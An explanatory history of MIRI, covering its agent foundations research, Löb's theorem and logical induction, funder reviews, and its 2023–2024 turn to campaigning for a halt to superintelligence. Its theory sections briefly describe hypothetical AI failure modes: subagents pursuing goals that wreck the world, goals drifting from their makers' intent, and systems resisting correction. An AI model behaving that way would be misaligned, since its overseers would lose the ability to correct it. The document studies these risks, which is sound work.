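# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed its agent foundations team and turned to campaigning for a halt to superintelligence

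## MIRI and its strategies before 2023

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American nonprofit that was among the first to worry about AI systems more intelligent than people. For most of its history it did technical research meant to make such systems safe to build. Since 2023 it has mainly tried to persuade governments and the public that nobody should build them, at least for now.

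MIRI's work constantly uses three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the mental work humans can. Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. MIRI worries most about systems that are more capable than their makers, because people may get no chance to correct them.

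Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has shaped its thinking ever since. Nate Soares became executive director at the start of June 2015 and is now president. Malo Bourgon ran operations under Soares for years before becoming chief executive in 2023.

### From speeding up AI to studying its dangers

According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, which is nearly the opposite of MIRI's present aim. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption when he first closely examined what he then called the Friendly AI problem, and around 2003 the institute turned to the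 problem now called alignment.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities. It wanted more people to take existential risks (those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects) seriously, and to reason better in general. The "rationality community" that gathers on the forum LessWrong owes a lot to this period. The institute also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, until Singularity University acquired the conference in December 2012. The institute agreed at the same time to change its own name so that people wouldn't confuse the two brands, and in January MIRI (2013) announced the name it has used since. A month later, on its new website, MIRI (2013) said it had recently shifted its focus away from "movement-building".

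In 2013 MIRI's main programme became agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what it means for a system to reason, hold goals, trust its successors and act inside the world it reasons about. MIRI published its first formal agenda for this research in 2014.

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares called the aim of this work "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 when they asked what happens if you subtract it from both sides of an equation. A student today can learn coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought that "optimization", and the idea of "aiming" an AI at a task, were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. Nobody at MIRI expected the work to yield a blueprint for a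 safe AGI.

He also thought developers could reach AGI without resolving this. Evolution produced human intelligence by selecting for genetic fitness, without any understanding of how intelligence works, but humans then invented birth control, which lets them have sex without reproducing. If developers reach AGI by a similar kind of search, the system's internal goals may differ from the ones they selected for. Soares wanted a theory good enough to prevent that before anyone reached AGI.

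### The research push of 2017

In the spring of 2017 MIRI's senior staff decided that AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought. They did not agree on dates, but on average they now gave moderately higher odds to AGI before 2035. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as part of the evidence. Within months AlphaGo had gone from losing to professional players to beating the best of them, and MIRI's researchers thought it had done so with contemporary techniques and no great conceptual advance.

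So they opened a second line of work. Soares's ratings of MIRI's public research in the same update are a small sign of where the effort was going. On a five-point scale, he had given the work on reasoning under logical uncertainty (roughly, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements) the top mark in both 2015 and 2016. For 2017 he forecast a two, partly because of how the researchers would divide their time.

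The new directions grew out of ideas from Yudkowsky, Soares and the researcher Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor of the work around 2015. The most ambitious strand sought an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind almost all modern AI. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. It works very well, but the developers largely cannot understand the inner workings of the resulting system. MIRI wanted a different low-level foundation for optimisation that would be as broadly applicable but transparent from the start. A second strand looked for pieces of cognition that a person could inspect and understand as cognition, without returning to the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI. The researchers also wanted to put some of the deeper alignment problems into software and experiment on them.

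Much of this work involved writing code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares wrote that MIRI's algorithms would not compete with ordinary machine learning any time soon at tasks such as recognizing pictures of cats, and that the case for them still rested mostly on abstract argument, with few demonstrations.

Apart from the ideas, the push was attractive because MIRI could staff it. Agent foundations had depended on what Soares called a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, but good engineers could contribute to the new work. In December, MIRI (2017) announced its first engineering hires and a goal of adding about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. Spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to around $3.5 million a year later, according to its next fundraiser (MIRI, 2018). By 2020 it was above $7 million, though some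 of that paid for moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

### Research kept private by default

MIRI had planned to keep the exploratory work private through late 2017. In November 2018, Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

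The reason outsiders remember is the fear of speeding up AI. Soares explained it with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic computes with upper and lower bounds, so one always knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so if insights about alignment are like that, MIRI should publish them widely. Probability theory cannot classify a photograph by itself, yet it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. An insight of this kind might help people build AGI sooner, and Soares did not think anyone could reliably tell in advance which kind they had.

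He gave at least as much weight to how working in public affected the researchers' own thinking. They knew that an idea might turn out to be dangerous, so they had been shying away from whole areas before they had any ideas there. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. Writing up half-formed ideas for strangers also took time, and he doubted that strangers would get much from them.

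Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks, and expected MIRI to face most of them in full. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess recruits, would get less criticism from outside scientists, and would give donors less information to judge it by. In *On MIRI's new research directions*, a forum thread about the announcement, one commenter found the policy "quite sensible" simply as a way of staying focused. Under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a commenter was still calling the secrecy a poor strategy for raising money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimate how much of MIRI's silence comes from fear of accelerating AI, and that the organisation mainly wants donors who will fund odd experiments without a full justification for each.

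In the 2018 announcement, five years before MIRI decided to put outreach ahead of research, Soares insisted that it was not doing outreach of any kind. He wrote that plenty of other people concerned about AGI were already working on persuasion and on building up the field, and that MIRI's advantage lay in working directly on the research.

### "Largely failed"

At the end of 2019, MIRI still described "steady progress" on the new directions but expressed some disappointment about concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project "has, at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting less concrete progress than expected and a "scaling back".

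Soares did not know why the project had failed. It could have been poor execution, the difficulty of the subject, or a flaw in the underlying theory, though he and others still had some hope for the theory. He was more confident that the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might come, and on that view it should be dropped even if it had some promise. Some staff left, some stayed to try to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments. Outsiders have never been well placed to judge which of the three explanations is right, because so little of the work was public.

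Soares's phrase "largely failed" referred to MIRI's 2017 push, though people often take it as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. The 2017 research was not "public-facing" and sought an alternative to gradient descent. Agent foundations was older, mostly mathematical, and had produced a good deal of published work. The two had run side by side, and in 2018 MIRI was recruiting for them separately, at a much slower pace for agent foundations. In the update that announced the failure, MIRI named two theoretical frameworks in the agent foundations style, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of 2020.

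The confusion is understandable, because Soares had described the new directions as attacking the same sort of problem from new angles, and while working on them he unexpectedly found a solution to the original version of an old agent foundations problem. Some people also use "agent foundations" loosely, for any attempt at a basic theory of agency, which would include the 2017 push. A forum user who meant the phrase in this loose sense wrote that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations, and a MIRI employee replied that work on the original agenda was continuing.

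By 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares thought AGI was too close for any of MIRI's research programmes, including agent foundations, to succeed in time at the rate they were going. This was a judgement about speed, and it left open whether the mathematics was any good. The employee who commented on the 2025 fundraiser, speaking only for himself, thought it was, and called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time".

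The same comment dates the push that "didn't pan out" to 2020 and 2021, while MIRI's official accounts have it starting in 2017 and failing by December 2020. The commenter is probably talking about the same project. He describes an ambitious effort involving many people, and a footnote to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* gives 2020 as the year when the team was largest and spending highest, so he may be remembering the push at its peak. Some staff were also still trying to rescue it after the announcement, which would carry it into 2021. MIRI's summary of 2021 and 2022 mentions no other large research push. This is an inference, though, and he was writing from memory about five years later.

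### Regrouping, and "Death with Dignity"

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and did not find one. It kept supporting agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 work on a smaller scale, and its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares spent much of their time explaining why they were so pessimistic, partly through long written conversations with other alignment researchers, which MIRI began publishing in late 2021.

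The best-known publication from this period is "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", an essay Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that, since survival looked unattainable, people should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity.

Yudkowsky measured dignity in the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is therefore worth about one bit, and so is raising it from 0.0001% to 0.0002%. Someone maximising dignity in this sense does the same things as someone trying to save the world, but is motivated by a goal that stays attainable even when the absolute chance of survival is close to zero. Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage people from assuming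 convenient falsehoods. He thought people facing terrible odds tend to do this on the grounds that all is lost otherwise, and that after a few such assumptions they are making plans for a world that does not exist.

The date made it hard to tell how much of this he meant. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the only joking parts were the title and a closing answer in which Yudkowsky half-pretended the whole post was an April Fool's joke. The rest was sincere, but it was Yudkowsky's own view, not MIRI policy. His colleagues' views varied more than the title implied. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of failure at anywhere from 66% to 98%.

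Readers on LessWrong heavily upvoted the post but disagreed about how it would affect people. In one of the most prominent replies, a reader called the attitude tantamount to giving up. Another reader said the post had finally convinced him to try to solve alignment. A computer science student at MIT wrote that it had persuaded two of a group of three friends, himself included, to stay out of the field.

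In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish agreed with the strategy, which he considered identical to his own, but disliked the name. He found "dying with dignity" depressing because it makes most people think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a player who is almost certain to lose works out which unlikely draws, or "outs", could still win the game and plays for those. Ladish conceded that this framing might tempt people into the wishful planning that Yudkowsky was warning against, but replied that a player with no real outs should look for some.

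That is close to how MIRI was operating. When asked about its plan for solving alignment, one MIRI employee replied that it did not have one. MIRI would make sure that any idea with even "a tiny scrap of hope" got funding, there or elsewhere, and would put all its resources behind an idea that showed more than that. In the meantime, its researchers could pursue whatever work they thought best, and several of them continued with agent foundations.

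## What the agent foundations team studied and produced

At MIRI, "agent foundations" meant a list of problems that Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They drew up the list by asking what people would need to know to build a smarter-than-human system safely: how to make it reliably pursue whatever goals it was given, how to state good goals precisely enough to give it, and how to make sure it cooperated while its builders corrected their mistakes.

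Most of the list concerns reliability, which has four parts. Realistic world-models are about how an agent could learn about a world that contains the agent. Decision theory is about what makes one available action better than another. Logical uncertainty is about conclusions that follow from what you already know but that you haven't had time to work out. Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent more intelligent than yourself. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict such an agent. Soares and Fallenstein added corrigibility (getting a system to let people modify it or shut it down) and value learning (getting it to learn what people want).

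"Agent foundations" in the narrow sense means this list, with some later additions. Some people use the phrase more loosely for any basic theory of agency. The team that MIRI closed in 2024 worked mostly on the list and on ideas that grew out of it.

Soares and Fallenstein explained the point of such work with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a mechanical calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and chess moves don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers know from Shannon's description what a practical chess program is approximating. MIRI wanted an equivalent description for general intelligence before anyone built the practical version, because it did not trust testing alone. Soares and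 Fallenstein cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, given the task of designing an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

### Four problems for an agent inside its world

The best-known account of the research is *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, which began as a series of illustrated posts. *Embedded Agency* compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can alter her own mind.

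There is already a good theory of agents like Alexei: AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate (a program of length *n* gets weight 2<sup>−*n*</sup>), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. There is no comparable theory for agents like Emmy. Hutter has since worked on this gap himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter try to prove theorems establishing the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as an embedded agent.

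Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four, which they regard as overlapping views of one problem.

**Decision theory.** Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and choose the best input, but Emmy can't, because her choice is itself a fact about her world. Suppose she can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and she knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the $10. To work out what would happen if she took the $5, she would normally calculate a conditional probability, dividing by the probability that she takes the $5. That probability is zero, so the answer is 0/0. Another problem arises if Emmy plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact duplicate. Standard causal reasoning holds the duplicate's move fixed and recommends betrayal, although the two are bound to make the same move.

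**Embedded world-models.** A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of complete hypotheses about the world and rules them out as evidence comes in. Emmy is too small to hold even one complete and accurate hypothesis, so her set does not contain the true one, and many of the usual mathematical guarantees fail. Her goals may also refer to things that a better theory describes differently. For example, an agent whose goal is to make diamond, defined by its atomic structure, has to work out what counts as diamond in the new theory when it learns quantum physics.

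**Robust delegation.** Emmy may want to build a more capable successor, or become one, and she needs it to go on serving her goals. One danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what you care about once you optimize hard for it. A basketball team picked by height alone will be worse than the general link between height and ability would suggest. The successor also has trouble helping Emmy, like an adult trying to help a toddler whose wishes are inconsistent and who will seem to want almost anything if asked the right questions.

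**Subsystem alignment.** Emmy may hand part of a task to a process that does its own optimising. If she wants to save the world and sets up a subagent that only wants to make money, the subagent may propose plans that make money but wreck the world. She can also create such subagents by accident, whenever she searches a space of possibilities rich enough to contain agents. Soares's worry about evolution and birth control was an example of this.

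### Why an agent cannot simply trust its own kind of reasoning

One obstacle to robust delegation comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a consistent formal system T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □P for the statement "T proves P", which T can itself express. Löb's theorem is then:

> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. Although this only expresses confidence in T, Löb's theorem shows that T can prove it only for statements P that T also proves.

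The proof uses Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences to build a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Assume that T proves □P → P.

1. If T proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining the two would give a proof of P. T can carry out this argument itself, so T proves □L → □P.
2. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves □L → P.
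3. But □L → P is just what L says, so T proves L.
4. T therefore also proves □L, and from step 2 it proves P.

Now take an agent A that acts only when T proves that the action is safe. A is thinking of building a more intelligent successor, B, which will follow the same rule and use the same T. A cannot list everything B will ever do and check each item, because if it could, B would not be more intelligent in any useful sense. A needs a general argument:

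1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever B does will be safe.

A can establish the first line by reading B's code. The second line is □P → P, where P is "action *x* is safe", and A needs it for every *x* that B might consider. By Löb's theorem, if T proves the second line for some *x*, T also proves that *x* is safe. If T proved it for every *x*, T would prove every action safe, including the catastrophic ones. So A can't have both a sound proof system and this argument for trusting B. When P is a contradiction, the second line is equivalent to the consistency of T, and the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

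A can approve a B that uses plain T if A itself uses a stronger system, made by adding to T the axiom that T's proofs are reliable. But B can then approve only a successor with a still weaker system, so A has to start with enough extra axioms for every later generation. A technical adviser who reviewed this work for the funder Open Philanthropy suggested adding such axioms up to any finite depth. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that such approaches help "in a sense" but miss the underlying problem. MIRI was using the failure as a clue to what was missing from current theories of reasoning, and had no plans to run agents based on formal arithmetic.

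Agents that trust their successors without any such argument have the opposite problem. Each one can put off a task because it trusts the next to do it, so the task never gets done. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. A good theory has to avoid both failures.

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to take $5 when it could have taken $10. Suppose an agent looks for a proof that the $5 is worth more to it, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5, and P would be true. The first half would be correct, and the second half would be true by default because the agent doesn't take the $10. This reasoning can be carried out in the agent's proof system, so the agent can prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true), and by Löb's theorem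 it can prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, so giving it more time doesn't prevent the mistake.

Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff studied the successor problem in 2013 under the name "tiling agents". They wanted properties that repeat from each agent to the next, like tiles across a floor. By the time of "Embedded Agency", the positive results applied only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a "good enough" outcome. Demski later made tiling the centre of his research. In his version, one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other given the chance. He set out this definition after leaving MIRI, in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). It applies to an AI system that might rewrite itself, to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and to an AI system that has to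 let people make their own decisions about it.

Another of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that this mattered for real AI systems, which don't decide what to do by proving theorems. The adviser expected the difficulty to disappear for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from experience, as people do. Soares agreed with most of this and pointed out that humans more or less manage to trust themselves, but he still wanted a theory of how they could. As Demski and colleagues note, the researcher Stuart Armstrong had already observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Soares and Fallenstein wrote that many of the obstacles carried over into early attempts to combine probability with logic, so a great deal depended on finding a good way to combine the two.

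### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from arithmetic, and the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in a consequence as in its premises. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has computed it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposed a different standard for reasoners with limited time to think.

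They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day the reasoner posts prices at which traders can buy or sell, while a slow theorem prover settles claims one by one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same result, defines the criterion as the requirement that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if its strategy runs in polynomial time, meaning that the computation it needs does not grow too quickly from day to day. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, judged against every outcome that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out.

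Suppose that there is no fast way to compute late digits of π and that a tenth of them are 7s. If the reasoner prices shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for every large *n*, a trader can sell them. The trader receives 20 cents for each share and pays out $1 on one in ten, so it makes 10 cents a share on average. It can limit its losses by keeping its stakes small relative to its past winnings, and still make unlimited money in the long run. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner must move these prices towards 10 cents long before anyone computes the digits.

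The same pressure makes prices consistent with logic. Suppose a program's output on some input cannot be both 0 and 1, but the reasoner prices each possibility at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and will owe at most $1. If the reasoner keeps making this mistake, whether on the same program or on new ones, the trader's profit has no limit. The criterion allows an isolated mistake because the profit from it is finite. It therefore guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, and a reasoner can satisfy it while being badly wrong for a very long time.

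The idea resembles an old argument for probability theory, that a rational person's beliefs should not let a bookmaker devise a set of bets that is sure to lose them money. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened this requirement by counting only bookmakers who can work out their bets efficiently. They also proved that a computable algorithm can meet the weaker standard. Roughly, the algorithm pools these bookmakers into one firm, caps what each can lose, and searches every day for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit.

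Many properties that researchers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty follow from this one criterion. In the limit, the reasoner's beliefs are consistent. It learns what its own current probabilities are without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem blocks for agents relying on proof. But a logical inductor only forms beliefs and does not choose actions or even decide what to think about, so the result did not solve the problem of building a trustworthy successor. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses computing resources so inefficiently.

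### Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

Garrabrant later worked on Emmy's lack of a fixed boundary with her world. In 2020 he introduced the Cartesian frame, a table in which each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each cell is the world that results. Many such tables can describe the same set of possible worlds. The agent might be a footballer in one table and the whole team in another. Researchers can compare the tables mathematically to work out, for example, when one agent is part of another, or what each can bring about whatever the environment does.

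In 2021 he followed this with finite factored sets, a framework for studying time and causation. A factored set is a finite set of possibilities with a way to specify each one by independent choices, as suit and rank specify a playing card. The "history" of a variable is the smallest set of choices that determines its value. Whether a card is red has only suit in its history, while whether it is a red ace has both suit and rank. If one variable's history lies inside another's, the first counts as coming no later than the second. If two histories have no choices in common, the variables are independent. Researchers usually study causation with Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which require them to choose a list of variables first. Garrabrant's framework allows any variable that can be defined on the set, and it handles variables that are exact functions of each other better.

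### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, reviewed MIRI's research to decide how much to give it. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months or so, all from the agent foundations agenda. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about reflective reasoning in a theorem prover. MIRI favoured work by newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

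Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews, two for each paper except the one on theorem provers, which had one because qualified reviewers were hard to find. MIRI had not written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda, particularly its relevance to safety.

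The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the theorem-prover paper, which its outside reviewer admired. The advisers discussed the output as a whole, and Open Philanthropy compared it to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

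Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and gave it $500,000 instead. Its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers: it was unsure of its own assessment, valued MIRI's early role in describing the alignment problem, and hoped the grant would bring more people and more varied ideas into the field.

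MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date and called the reviews "generally negative". Soares, who wrote the announcement, found the criticisms reasonable on the whole and had predicted much of the reaction. Before the reviews, he estimated a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would rate "Inductive Coherence" as good, and an 8% chance for "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays". In his reply, Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own. The first showed how to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships and the second how to learn statistical patterns, but the simplest methods for each were incompatible. Trying to reconcile these methods had led to logical induction, which most of the reviewers had not seen.

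That is a good answer about those two papers, but MIRI's general defence is harder to assess. Yudkowsky had written beforehand that techniques usable in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores that would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem. He regarded difficult-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". MIRI also told Open Philanthropy to expect unimpressed reviewers whether or not it had made substantial progress. Both points may be right, but if so, a donor can learn very little from outside review about whether the research is going well.

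Soares thought most of the disagreement came from two of his beliefs. He expected alignment to be much harder without a principled understanding of how a system reasons, and he thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI came first. The first belief is still disputed, but the second has held up poorly, since all of today's leading systems are based on deep learning.

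Logical induction improved MIRI's standing with its funder. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed the result very positively. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It remained sceptical on balance, but now saw a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It gave about $2.7 million more in 2019, when its view of the basic arguments for and against had changed little, and $7.7 million in 2020. These later grants were for general support and came during the years of MIRI's private research, so they are weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of agent foundations by then.

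## How the team was closed and researcher support ended, 2023–2024

The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to enlarge it. In 2023 MIRI decided to put most of its effort into warning the public and governments, and by mid-2024 it no longer employed the team.

### The turn to public communication

By late December 2022, MIRI had joined those calling for an end to AGI development, a MIRI employee recalled in the comments on *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023). It did so mostly on principle, "for lack of any better ideas" than sharing its real views and hoping this would help. It became optimistic about policy later, in 2023.

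In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview on the podcast Bankless, and in March *TIME* magazine published his article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large AI training runs. He then gave a TED talk. According to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing.

People at MIRI had long avoided talking too much about how powerful AI could get, because they expected such talk to excite others and make them develop it faster. In a comment on the 2023 announcement, one of the newer staff members explained that many colleagues had changed their minds, because AI development was by then attracting so much energy and attention that they no longer thought silence would help.

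That October, MIRI wrote that it would continue to support technical research programmes, but that research was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future".

### Bourgon takes over from Soares

The October announcement was mainly about who ran MIRI. As executive director, Soares had concentrated on strategy and research while Bourgon handled much of the daily management. They put Bourgon in charge on a trial basis in February 2023 and made the change official in June. Soares became president and stayed on the board. Yudkowsky became the board's chair, which MIRI said reflected how much weight his views already carried. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage its research and Gretta Duleba to manage its communications.

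Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund work he chose. MIRI also funded research as an organisation. When asked about the new priorities, a MIRI employee replied that MIRI would "definitely continue to host/fund research".

Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, hadn't seen "many hopeful paths before us". This had changed somewhat over the previous year, as wider awareness of AI opened new political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

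A reader asked why, if morale was so low, Soares called the change largely "an enshrinement of the status quo". Bourgon answered that the phrase referred to the management work he had already been doing. He said that most people at MIRI had felt the situation growing more dire over the past few years, and that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research directions they had been most optimistic about and found little in any others. Both showed their despair openly, and he thought that so much of it from the chief executive and the founder had been rough on the organisation. He hoped to "rally the troops" better than Soares had.

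Bourgon did not name the directions the two had lost hope in. His description fits the 2017 push at least as well as agent foundations, so it isn't evidence that MIRI had already decided to close the team.

### An alignment team that ended earlier

By the time of the announcement, a separate group of MIRI researchers had spent about a year on alignment and was reviewing its results. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa had started the group in September 2022, with Soares as a part-time mentor, and three others joined later. They first studied what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities carry over to many new areas but its alignment does not. They ended up studying idealised forms of goal-directed thinking, a topic close to agent foundations.

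*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a dialogue in which several members assessed the project. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by what they had produced. They would examine a problem, find it intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days or months. Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Soares met the team for about four hours a day in one week out of six. He also withheld most of his detailed ideas because he considered them too close to insights that could speed up AI.

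Jeremy Gillen, another member, had a much better time and learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. But he too called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. In one of his examples, he wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. Barnett noticed that the agent in their first attempt couldn't plan to acquire evidence. To fix this, the agent had to model its own future planning. This gave Gillen more respect for the older work on logical induction and Vingean reflection, because he had run into the reasons for it by accident.

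Soares had recently watched another attempt at basic research produce very little. But the team was young and its mentor was often absent, so its failure is weak evidence about whether agent foundations could succeed.

### Research in the plans for early 2024

In January 2024 Bourgon set out the new strategy. MIRI would pursue an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, explain its views to a broad audience, and keep investing in a portfolio of research, including technical alignment and work supporting policy and communications. Bourgon warned that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding soon enough unless policy gave it more time. But he said MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding its research team.

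Thiergart, who managed that research, said in a footnote that she disagreed with the overall choice. She accepted that MIRI could contribute to a short-term push for regulation, but thought its greater advantage in the medium to long term was in research. She wanted the research to shift towards supporting regulation, for example by using MIRI's experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks. She also expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

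In April, Stewart repeated that MIRI was "continuing to support various technical research programs". He also announced a technical governance team, which would research how rules for AI could be checked and enforced. The team consisted of Thiergart and Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. MIRI was recruiting for this team about two months before it parted with its agent foundations researchers.

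*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), published on 29 May, gave the ranking more exactly: policy, communications and technical governance research now came ahead of technical alignment research. Bourgon had put both kinds of research under one heading in January, but only technical governance research had a growing place in MIRI's plans.

### The announcement of June 2024

In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue their work as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI progressed quickly, they increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities.

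They had reached the same judgement by 2022, and it is part of their argument for seeking a halt before funding research. MIRI still praised the team's "stellar work" in the newsletter and called it a real attempt at one of the most important problems humanity faces. Organisations usually praise departing staff, so this proves little by itself, but people at MIRI said similar things in less formal settings. Lack of money doesn't explain the decision, as MIRI had reserves of about $20 million the previous October.

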